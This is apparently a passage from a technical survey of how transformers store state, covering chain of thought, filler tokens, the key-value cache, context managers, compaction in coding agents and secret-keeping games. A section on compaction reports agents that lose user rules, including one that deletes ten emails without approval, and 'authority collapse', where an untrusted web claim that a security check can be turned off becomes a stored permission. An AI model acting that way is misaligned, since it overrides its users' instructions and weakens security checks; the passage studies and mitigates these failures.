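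*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why most researchers think no cleverer method exists. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a polynomial number of gates, each of which can take any number of inputs, and some of which output the majority value of their inputs. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, the two classes would be equal. Nobody has proved that they differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether TC⁰ even contains every problem that a computer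 can solve in polynomial time.

This argument works only with five or more cups, because the rearrangements of four or fewer split into simpler parts that TC⁰ circuits can handle.

The limit also applies only to arbitrarily long lists. By repeatedly merging swaps in pairs, a model with several dozen layers could in principle handle more swaps than fit in its context window. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that transformers trained to track rearrangements learned either something close to this merging or a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements.

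An internal state isn't enough either. Merrill and colleagues also studied state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, which carry a state forward by the rule

new state = A × old state + B × input

In state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, the matrix A either stays the same for every input or only rescales each number in the state separately. Such models provably stay within TC⁰, as transformers do. In experiments with rearrangements of five objects, transformers, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers all failed to learn the task as sequences grew longer, while a simple recurrent network needed only one layer. A state-space model also learned the task with one layer once the input could change the whole matrix A, so that a swap could move one number into another's place. Four numbers are then enough for the state, according to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026).

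### Writing down the arrangement

If a transformer writes out the arrangement after each swap, each step needs only a short calculation. To produce "C D E B A" in the example, it needs only the previous line, "C B E D A", and the swap "2 and 4". The thousandth swap takes the same amount of work as the first. As Li and colleagues put it, writing a token back as input resets its depth to zero, so a result that has reached the top layer can go through all the layers again.

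They tested this by training small transformers on sequences of five-object rearrangements in three ways. One group learned to give only the final answer. Another also learned to predict the intermediate arrangements, but never received them as input. The third wrote them out as a chain of thought. Only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 would give. The second group's results show that the extra training information alone wasn't enough.

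Li and colleagues scored the chain-of-thought models on their probability of predicting every token of a correct chain, given the correct tokens before each one. A single wrong token counts as a failure, but the measure doesn't test whether a model can continue from its own mistakes, as it must when it generates its own chain.

Shallow transformers did reasonably well on an easier task, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, when intermediate results served only as training targets. The remainder doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so in theory a fixed number of layers can be enough.

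### What different numbers of written steps add

The general theorems relate the number of written steps to n, the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues proved most of the following:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
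| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

With no limit on the text, it can simulate any Turing machine.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few possible texts of that length. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and then writes 10, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. If the model wrote 1,000 such tokens, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, far too many to try at once.

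A transformer can compute more in the same number of rounds if each round passes on more than a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that with about log n rounds, a transformer that feeds its full lists of numbers back through its layers is strictly more powerful than one that writes tokens. Merging swaps repeatedly takes about log n rounds, but each round has to pass on a whole set of partial results.

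Li and colleagues' proof for longer chains treats the text as a list of a circuit's intermediate results. Suppose a circuit first computes c = NOT a and then d = b AND c. With a = 0 and b = 1, the transformer writes 1 for c. At the next step, attention fetches the values of b and c from the text, and the feedforward part computes d = 1. In general, T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. The position codes specify which gate comes next and where its inputs are, so this construction uses a different transformer for each input length.

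Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all input lengths and show that t written steps can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine moves back and forth along a tape and overwrites symbols, but the transformer can only add to the end of its text, so it writes a log of every move and every symbol. To read the tape, it adds up the past moves to find its current position, then reads the symbol in the latest entry made at that position and ignores older ones.

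Finding that entry takes extra computation because attention computes averages, not sums. Position 3 appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/10 after ten, so the two values don't match directly. The transformer also computes 1/6 and 1/10, and forms the vectors (3/6, 1/6, −3/6, −1/6) and (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10). Normalising scales both vectors to the same length, which makes them identical, so attention can match them.

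The proof assumes that attention can focus entirely on the best match, that a position doesn't attend to itself, and that the normalising step can work on part of a list, which is slightly more general than in standard transformers. It requires numbers with about log n bits of precision. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

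### Tokens that carry no information

In the cups example, each written line both stores a result and gives the network another pass through its layers. *Filler tokens* separate these two effects. If a program always adds the same 100 dots after a question, the dots carry no information, but the network still computes keys and values for each one.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small four-layer transformers on a matching task. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With 12 strings of three digits, there are 220 possible triples. A model that answered immediately got 66% right, close to chance, while a model that had filler tokens before its answer got 100% with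 a fifth of the training steps.

The dots help by giving the network more places to work in parallel. In one layer, each dot's position can add a different pair of strings. The next layer can check whether a third string completes any of these sums, and the final position collects the results. When Pfau and colleagues froze the network and retrained only its last attention layer to work with some of the dots, accuracy rose with the number of dots kept and reached 98% with 60% of them.

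Filler tokens, such as dots, make a transformer's computation wider but not deeper, so a transformer with a polynomial number of them stays within TC⁰. Filler tokens therefore can't replace written arrangements when tracking arbitrarily many swaps, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

Models also had difficulty learning to use filler. Those trained only on filler sequences stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 strings. The models that succeeded had also trained on written solutions that listed all the pair sums, which the network can compute independently of one another. When each step in the written solutions depended on the result of the previous one, as steps in human reasoning usually do, eight of nine training runs failed to transfer to filler.

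Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler tokens, but newer models do. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large models that had no special training with filler:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
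| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

A question in the last task might give ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and ask for 3da − 79. Each result depends on the one before (51, 102, 81, 243, 164), but the chain is short enough for a fixed number of layers to compute. The filler dots made a difference only when they came after the question, as one would expect, because a position can't draw on later tokens.

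Brauer and colleagues also compared how DeepSeek V3 solved these equations with dots and with written steps. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate result appeared in the network's internal numbers just before the model wrote it down. With dots, earlier results appeared in lower layers and later ones in higher layers, as they did when the model answered immediately. The model had spread its usual single-pass computation over more positions, but it was not calculating step by step.

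To check that the model used what it had computed at the dots, they transplanted parts of the key-value cache between questions. In 500 pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, they replaced one question's cache entries for 100 dots with the other's, leaving the text unchanged. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the cache can hold results that appear in no token. This is compatible with the deletion argument because these results follow from the question. Rebuilding the cache from the text would replace the transplanted entries with the originals.

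### What a written step has to contain

A written step can replace an internal state only if it records everything from the past that later steps need and can't get elsewhere. For the cups, one line of five letters is enough. Models that simulate computer programs already work this way. The models in *Debugging code world models* (2026) write out the program's variables after every command.

If some swaps may not have happened, a single arrangement no longer describes the situation. In general, the model needs a probability for each of the 120 arrangements. Learning which cup is in one position still leaves 24 of them possible.

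The model has to find both the last arrangement and the next swap to apply. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) adds signposts that let the model find the next swap even when the swaps in the prompt are out of order. In one version of its test, each swap has a 90% chance of repeating the one before, so the model can't easily tell its place from the swaps themselves. The paper also includes a shorter format in which the model writes only the values that changed. This saves tokens, but the model then has to search back for the latest value of everything else, as in the Turing machine simulation.

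The way text is split into tokens can also limit how well it works as memory. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of thought as a cycle in which the network turns its internal numbers into tokens and then rebuilds them from those tokens. If the word "strawberry" enters the model as the two tokens "straw" and "berry", the model can't see individual letters, and counting the r's step by step may fail even if every step is sound. OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained to reason in text, got only about 50% right on arithmetic tasks with strings of 30 to 40 characters. Changing the format so that tokens matched the units to be counted improved results greatly, and with a good format the much smaller GPT-4o-mini could outperform o1. Newer models have overtaken both, but any model that carries its results forward as tokens still needs those tokens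 to match the units it is working with.

### Does a transformer have a state after all?

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, argue that decoder-only transformers are a kind of recurrent network. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A layer of a recurrent network takes the current token's numbers and the previous state, and produces new numbers and a new state.
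2. The state doesn't have to be a single list of fixed size. It can be a table whose number of rows grows over time.
3. A decoder layer takes the current token's numbers and a table of earlier keys and values. It adds a row for the current token and produces new numbers.
4. So a decoder-only transformer is a recurrent network whose state gains one row with each token.

The third premise correctly describes what a transformer with a cache does. The second is a very permissive choice of definition. If a state may grow without limit, it can be a copy of the whole input so far, and then any system that responds to its history, including a giant lookup table, counts as recurrent.

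Oren and colleagues say that their argument also applies to transformers that run without a cache. Such a transformer receives the whole text and recomputes everything at each step, so no values inside it carry over, and it has no internal state under the definition used so far. Whether a transformer with a cache has internal state depends on what counts as the current input. If the input is only the newest token, the cache is a state, as Zhu and colleagues treat it, but if the input is the whole text, the cache only saves recomputation. Zhoubian and colleagues take a position in between, classing the cache as a "transient computational state" that doesn't work as a separate store.

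The model's expected behavior is the same under both descriptions. Under either one, the text and the weights are enough to continue a run on another machine, apart from differences caused by rounding and the program's random draws.

Calling a transformer "recurrent" can give the wrong idea of how much serial computation it does, though. In an ordinary recurrent network, a value in the state after 1,000 tokens may be the result of 1,000 updates in a row. In a transformer, a result computed in layer 5 can affect later positions only from layer 6 upwards. With 60 layers, no chain of updates inside the network can be longer than 60 layers, however many rows the cache has. A result can return to the first layer only as a written token. Keiblinger therefore reserves the term "recurrence-complete" for networks that can repeatedly apply any update rule to their previous state, which excludes transformers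 with a fixed number of layers.

Oren and colleagues treat the cache as a growing state, a view that is most useful when memory is limited because it raises the question of how large the cache needs to be. Their method, TOVA, sets a maximum number of rows and, whenever the cache exceeds it, drops the row that currently gets the least attention. They tested it on models with about 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens. When predicting the text of books, the models did almost as well with 512 rows as with all 4,096, and the smaller cache made one of them 4.8 times as fast. Answering questions about scientific papers required about half of the full 4,096 rows, probably because the answer may depend on a single detail far back in the text. In a test of story writing, GPT-4 preferred the full model's story to the TOVA version in 47% of cases when TOVA kept 256 rows, but in only 6%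 when it kept 1,024.

Dropping rows also makes it impossible to reproduce the cache by running the network on only the remaining tokens. The network computed the remaining keys and values while the dropped rows were still available, so they may contain traces of the dropped tokens. Rebuilding the cache requires replaying the entire text and dropping the same rows at the same points. If the program has also discarded the old text, nobody can rebuild the cache, and it has become an internal state in the full sense.

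## Summaries, notes and files when the context is limited

When a text outgrows the context window, the program around the model, called the *context manager*, has to choose what to place in the window at each step. It might drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary or save it to a file. The network is the same in all three cases, but the system can remember very different amounts.

### Model, decoding rule and context manager

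Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a system as three parts that stay the same for inputs of every length. The transformer T has a window of N tokens, and the decoding rule D picks the next token from its probabilities. The context manager C keeps a text r, which can be longer than the window. It fills the window from r before each step and updates r afterwards:

w = C₁(r)

t = D(T(w))

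r′ = C₂(r, t)

These are the loop equations from the beginning with new names.

What such a system can compute depends on how much it can store, so Cui and colleagues compare it with three kinds of machine. A Turing machine follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A constant-space machine has a fixed amount of working tape regardless of the length of its input, and a linear-space machine has working tape proportional to that length.

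The comparison is informative only if the context manager is simple. If C could run Python programs, the system could compute anything that a Turing machine can, even with a useless transformer. The main proofs therefore allow C only to cut, shift and append text and to query the model. Together with earlier work, they give these results:

| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
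|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most what a constant-space machine can |
| Treats the text as a queue and appends one token per step | Exactly what a linear-space machine can |
| Treats the text as a queue and appends one or two tokens per step | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write a separate memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

The last row is the easiest to understand because the memory can serve as the tape. The model reads one cell, looks up the rule, writes the new symbol and names the cell to read next.

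### Why a summary limits the system

With summaries, the model reads and writes as usual until its window is almost full. The context manager then adds an instruction to summarise, and the model's short summary replaces the text in the window. Any unread input follows the summary.

A Turing machine can simulate the transformer with N cells for the context window and a fixed number of extra cells to compute each step. It reads the input once, from left to right. The storage doesn't grow with the input, so constant space is enough.

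A system of this kind cannot, for example, check whether two strings of any length are identical. Suppose it can be in M conditions after reading the first string. Among any M + 1 possible first strings, at least two must leave it in the same condition. If the second string matches one of these two, the system gives the same answer whichever of them it read first, so it is wrong for one of them. Cui and colleagues also list recognising palindromes and checking binary additions as impossible for inputs of unlimited length.

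A sliding window that keeps only the newest N tokens has the same limit, because it makes the model a Markov chain with a finite number of states.

### A queue as a tape

The queue avoids this limit because the model reads from the start of the text instead of the end. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), the model sees only the first two symbols of a text. The context manager appends the model's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. If the model always outputs the first symbol it sees, the text rotates and nothing is lost, even though the model sees only two symbols at a time.

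To imitate a Turing machine, the system has to mark the place on the tape where the machine is working and move this mark left or right. Three rules move it to the left:

- If neither symbol has the mark, output the first symbol unchanged.
- If the second symbol has the mark, output the first symbol with a mark.
- If the first symbol has the mark, output it without the mark.

Here is what happens to the text A B C D when the mark, shown by brackets, is on C:

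| Step | Text | Model sees | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B (C) D | A B | A |
| 2 | B (C) D A | B (C) | (B) |
| 3 | (C) D A B, with B marked | (C) D | C |
| End | D A (B) C | | |

After three steps, the mark is on B. The text has also rotated, but the order around the circle is the same.

Moving the mark to the right is much slower. Each output depends on a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information can only travel left, and the mark has to go almost all the way round the circle. One marker stays behind to show where the move began. Another circles the text, and a third advances one place for each full circuit, as a clock's minute hand advances one minute for each turn of the second hand. With n symbols, the move takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, which is 41 steps for four symbols and about a billion for 1,000.

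In the full construction, each symbol of the text combines a tape symbol, a marker and, at the machine's current position, the machine's state. The text therefore stores everything that changes during the run, and the model only has to store the rules.

If the system deletes one symbol and appends one at every step, the text keeps its original length, so the system can't do more than a linear-space machine. To simulate a full Turing machine, it is enough to let the model output two symbols when the simulated machine moves past the end of its tape, so that the text grows by one. Cui and colleagues complete the proof of the linear-space result by constructing a transformer with a two-token window for any table of rules that turns two tokens into one.

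Schuurmans and colleagues also tried this with an existing model. They started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, which can imitate any other Turing machine. Its queue version has 2,027 rules, 16 of which output two symbols. They found a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly with randomness switched off. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and did the same with a Llama 4 model.

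They then repeated the test with networks that had random weights, training only a code that translated each symbol into the network's input and the network's output back into symbols. Above a minimum size, the random networks could apply all the rules too. In Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM, trained parts similarly used whatever the random part computed.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models' reasoning failures are not caused by an inherent limit on what they can compute. This holds for a model together with its queue, but in these demonstrations the model works as a table of about 2,000 entries and the queue holds all the memory. The queue also differs from ordinary text generation once the text is longer than the window, because the model reads the front of the text instead of the newest part.

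### What each proof allows to grow

Many papers prove that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, though not all in the same sense. Cui and colleagues object that most of the proofs let the transformer grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's chain-of-thought proof, for example, needs a context window that holds the input and every written step, and numerical precision that slowly increases. Using a new transformer for each input length is more like building a new circuit for each length than like using one computer that accepts any input.

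Li and Wang (2025) showed that the precision can stay fixed and that the context window only has to match the memory of the simulated machine, which may be far smaller than its number of steps. Zhou and Lu (2026) reduce the window further in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* by running the same layers L times for each token. Each token then represents L steps of the machine, so both the window and the number of tokens shrink by a factor of L. The other intermediate results go into the key-value cache. The proof assumes that this cache already has the right contents at the start.

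In other proofs, the transformer stays fixed and the storage outside it can grow. Schuurmans (2023) used such an external memory. According to Cui and colleagues, he showed by experiment that a real model could perform every step, but did not construct a transformer that does so. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that an agent made of fixed-precision transformers, a memory module and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine.

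| Work | What grows with the problem |
|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Window and precision |
| Li and Wang | Window, in proportion to the simulated machine's memory |
| Zhou and Lu | The same window divided by the number of loops |
| Schuurmans (2023) | A memory that the model reads and writes |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | The queue |
| Qiao and colleagues | The agent's memory module |

Qiao and colleagues also prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought and the whole text in view. The codes for positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. If a transformer has L layers and its text has n tokens, changing one token other than the last changes the output by at most

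C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the transformer. In a long enough text, a single token can therefore no longer give the right answer a clear lead over the alternatives.

The length needed depends on C, which may be huge. Suppose attention can score one token 20 points higher than all the others. Weights grow exponentially with the score, so this token outweighs each of the others by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. It gets 99.8% of the attention among a million tokens, but only about 5% among ten billion.

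### How large a constant is

One objection to the constant-space result is that the constant is enormous. A window of N tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can hold V to the power N different sequences. For a million tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this is about 10 to the power 5.1 million. A laptop without external storage is also a constant-space machine, and people don't treat that as a practical problem.

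A million tokens of 17 bits each hold 17 million bits, or only about 2.1 megabytes. A system that relies on summaries can't do a task that requires remembering more than this at once, but it can run indefinitely on a task that needs only a page of notes. For a practitioner, the amount to remember therefore matters more than the length of the run.

A summary can also hold much less than the window. When a summary of 2,000 tokens replaces everything before it, it keeps at most 34,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. A larger window makes summaries less frequent, but doesn't let a summary of the same length hold more.

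Files remove this limit in principle, but the proofs assume that the model applies every rule correctly. Moving the mark one place to the right in a queue of 1,000 symbols takes about a billion steps, so a model that made one mistake in a million steps would make about 1,000 mistakes. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained model stores the right things, because the theorems only show how much a system could store.

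### Reasoning from the last few thousand tokens

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can reason for a long time with only a short piece of its own text in its context. The method, Delethink, stops the model after about 8,000 tokens and restarts it with the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the next restart. With four restarts, it can produce 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total.

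The program also clears the key-value cache at each restart and recomputes it from only the tokens that remain. Unlike the shortened caches that Oren and colleagues tested, the new cache can't hold traces of deleted tokens, so the remaining text has to contain anything the model still needs.

Nobody asks the model for a summary, so it has to repeat important results before they drop out of its context. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on about 40,000 maths problems, rewarding each correct final answer. In three maths competitions, it did at least as well as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. A version limited to 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total scored 5.5% lower, so the later chunks were useful.

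Restarts also worked surprisingly well without special training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three sizes of the R1-Distill model, first with one continuous text of up to 32,000 tokens and then with restarts:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 29.3 → 37.2 | 54.4 → 64.1 | 68.9 → 71.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 23.6 → 29.5 | 40.5 → 47.1 | 52.8 → 52.5 |
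| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.9 → 34.6 | 50.7 → 50.2 | 55.6 → 57.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 → 19.9 | 37.9 → 39.7 | 51.5 → 52.2 |

Part of the gain in maths probably comes from longer reasoning. With restarts, the models kept improving as their token limit rose towards 128,000, while without restarts the smallest one levelled off at about 32,000. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model that sees only a short text is less likely to stop. But extra length doesn't always help, because when they instead made the smallest model continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 24.6%.

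The method saves a lot of computation because the work attention requires grows with the square of the text length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for an average of 94,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 chip with continuous text, but 7 months with restarts.

How much text a model must carry over depends on the model and the task. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models did about equally well whether they kept 1,000 tokens or 7,000, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better when it kept more. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished.

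Crosswords are harder for this method than maths problems because the solver has to remember every word it has filled in, while a few intermediate results are often enough to continue a maths problem. On 7 by 7 grids, Qwen3 and the larger GPT-OSS 120B did about as well with restarts as without, but on 14 by 14 grids they did worse with restarts. The model loses a word from 10,000 tokens ago unless it has written it again since, and a larger grid has more such words.

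### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents usually replace old text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Cui and colleagues give the examples of the /compact command in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the /compress command in Google's Gemini CLI. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives two reasons for compaction. The context window is limited, and models often get worse at using a long text even when the window is far from full, a problem developers call context rot.

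A model that compacts its context has to predict what it will need later. *Context Compaction Theory* describes the problem as a game in which one player keeps a limited number of items and an opponent then asks a question that the first player must answer from those items alone. If there are 100 unrelated facts and room for ten, the opponent can always ask about one of the other 90. If the question is chosen at random, the first player has a one in ten chance of having kept the answer. To do better, the first player has to know which questions are likely.

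Agents seem to summarise their earlier text well enough to finish their tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that scores barely changed when two models with million-token windows began compaction at different lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. By default, the agent summarises its own text, and no other strategy consistently beat this, not even one that also saved the full old text to a file.

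One likely reason is that a coding task leaves most of its record in the project itself. An agent that has forgotten which functions it wrote can read the code. The files serve as external memory even if nobody meant them as notes, much like the slime mould's trail. But they don't usually show what the user has told the agent *not* to do.

When compaction replaces an agent's context with a summary, the summary can omit rules the agent still has to follow. ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild programs, has three rules against cheating. Agents must not copy the reference program or use the internet, and their implementation must be original. In the study of compaction-friendly benchmarks, the summary was missing about one of these rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, though this varied widely between models.

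Rules were lost fastest early on. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, only about 0.05 of the original three would have survived ten compactions (3 × (2/3)¹⁰), but about one did. After the first compaction, each later one dropped only about 7% of the remaining rules on average, so a rule that gets into the first summary has a fairly good chance of staying there.

### Failures of writing, persistence and reading

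Like the cart's register, text can fail at writing, at persistence or at reading.

An agent can lose a user's rules during compaction because the summary omits them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment, based on a reported incident, in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent follows this instruction at first. After compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval. The agent's context still includes the task but not the instruction to wait, so nothing seems wrong until the emails are gone.

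The experiment led to a larger set of tests for such side constraints, with 750 cases for each compaction method. In one part, SWE-Natural, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an average of 17% for the same tests and notes that agents usually did worse with compaction than without it. Most constraints survived if a separate step extracted them first and kept them in the context.

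Another method replaces old observations, such as the output of a command, with placeholders and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, it solved as many tasks as summarizing did, at a lower cost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* infers that constraints disappear because a model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter. This is plausible, since placeholders leave the user's words intact. But the number of solved tasks is weak evidence for it, because agents can solve tasks after losing the constraints.

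Memory can also fail when a note survives but its meaning changes. Suppose an agent reads on an unknown website that a security check is safe to turn off, and notes both the claim and its source. If the agent later merges its notes and keeps only "the security check is safe to turn off", the claim looks like an established fact or even a permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this *authority collapse* and reports it in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

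Keeping every note can cause trouble too, because the agent has to find the one that is still true. The store may contain both "the meeting is on Tuesday" and "the meeting is on Thursday". When facts changed in this way, agents with such stores did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted notes kept their accuracy up. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer avoids this problem because it can always find the latest entry.

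Saving the full text to a file preserves every word, but it helps only if the agent opens the file and searches for the right thing. This may be one reason why it didn't improve scores, although the scores had little room to improve. A rule missing from the summary is especially hard to recover, because the summary looks just like one for a task that never had the rule, so the agent has no reason to search for it.

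## Keeping a secret without private memory

A user can read a chat model's transcript, just as anyone in the room can see the lamp in the parity task. This rarely matters, but the host of a guessing game has to remember something that the other player must not see, so a shared transcript won't work as the host's memory.

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chat model as the first player. The user asks it to think of an object without naming it, and the model replies that it has done so. A person who gave this reply would normally have picked something, but the model may not have, because a random choice survives only as a token and the model has written only the reply. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it makes up each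 answer to fit the earlier ones, and that every object that fits them all remains possible.

They suggest a simple check in which the user gives up at the end, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply. The model runs again on the same text with new random draws, and sometimes it names a different object that also fits every earlier answer. It wouldn't do this if it had picked an object at the start. Getting the same object every time would prove less, because the answers may have ruled out every other object.

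*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it to a party game that the physicist John Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, each person who answers only needs to have in mind a word that fits all the earlier answers, and the group hasn't agreed on one beforehand.

### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, set out to prove that a chat model can't play such games properly. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows where each guessed letter occurs in it. Their theorem uses three definitions:

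- A *public-only chat agent* chooses each reply from the visible conversation alone, possibly with fresh randomness.
- An agent has *hidden-state consistency* if, for some fixed secret, every reply is the one that the rules require.
- An agent has *public underdetermination* if the conversation remains compatible with at least one other secret until the rules of the game single one out. In effect, the agent doesn't give the secret away.

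The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination.

To see how the proof works, suppose the user has guessed d, a and t, and the host has answered that the six-letter word has no d, an a in third place and a t in sixth place. Both "planet" and "quaint" fit. The user now guesses p. The host has to say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "quaint". But a public-only agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability in both. This probability can't be both 1 and 0, so the agent fails for at least one of the two words.

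### A host that always picks "planet"

A model's weights could make it play as if the word were "planet" whenever a conversation opens with this request. The model would work out the correct reply for "planet" from scratch at each turn. Its replies would all fit one fixed word, and after the guesses d, a and t, the conversation would still be compatible with "quaint". The model would therefore meet both conditions without any private memory, which makes it a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

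The proof shows only that an agent must fail for "planet" or for "quaint". This host would fail for "quaint", but "quaint" is never its secret. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the secret can vary while the public history stays the same. Baldelli and colleagues may have intended this, since their definition of the task requires the host to choose a secret privately. But the definition does not require that the host could have chosen a different secret.

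A corrected version is still informative. Suppose a public-only agent is certain to reply correctly, whatever the user asks next. Its reply probabilities depend only on its weights and the transcript, so these must already determine the correct reply to every possible question. If the questions can tell any two secrets apart, the weights and the transcript also determine the secret. Without private storage, then, the secret must be recomputable from the transcript and the weights:

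H(secret | transcript, weights) = 0

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With a private store that can take k values, H is at most log₂ k, so a host that picks freely among 1,000 words needs about ten private bits.

The secret can still vary between games if something in the transcript varies too. For example, the host could open with a randomly chosen game number, such as 4817, and its weights could assign a word to each number. The user would see the number but not know which word it stands for. Shanahan and colleagues mention this kind of solution in a footnote, in which the model records its object in the visible dialogue in encoded form.

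Whether this counts as keeping a secret depends on who is trying to discover the word. Anyone who can run the same model on the transcript can recover it, and a user who has played the "planet" host twice already knows it. An earlier abstract of *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* stated the theorem in terms of "secrecy and consistency". That version is correct if the other player has the model's weights and enough computing power, but an ordinary chat user has neither.

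### Deterministic and sampled decoding

If the program always picks the most likely token, two games with the same user messages are identical, so they can't have different secrets. But the model can still be inconsistent within a game, because the transcript grows with every guess and the model has to get the same word from each longer version. If it just looks for any word that fits the letters so far, it may pick "planet" on one turn and "quaint" on the next, even without randomness.

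When a program uses sampling, where the random draws enter affects whether a run has its own secret number before it has to reveal one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10, reply only "DONE", and name the number several turns later. If the program samples only the final answer, the number can differ between runs, but the runs are identical until the last question, so none of them had its own number before then. The same is true if the program samples every token and the visible text happens to be the same.

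Sampling doesn't rule out recomputation, though. If the weights strongly favour 7, the model can act as if it had chosen 7 in nearly every run. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about one of the ten numbers, with 200 separate runs for each number. If a model has settled on one number and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying yes add up to 1.

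For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 0.985 when the program sampled with little randomness. It answered yes to 7 in about 90% of runs, to 6 in 9%, and to the other numbers almost never. A model that recomputes 7 each time and stores nothing would give nearly the same results, so a sum close to 1 isn't evidence that a model stored a number. This model didn't recompute reliably in general, either. Its sum was 2.18 when it had only three numbers to choose from and the program used the usual amount of randomness.

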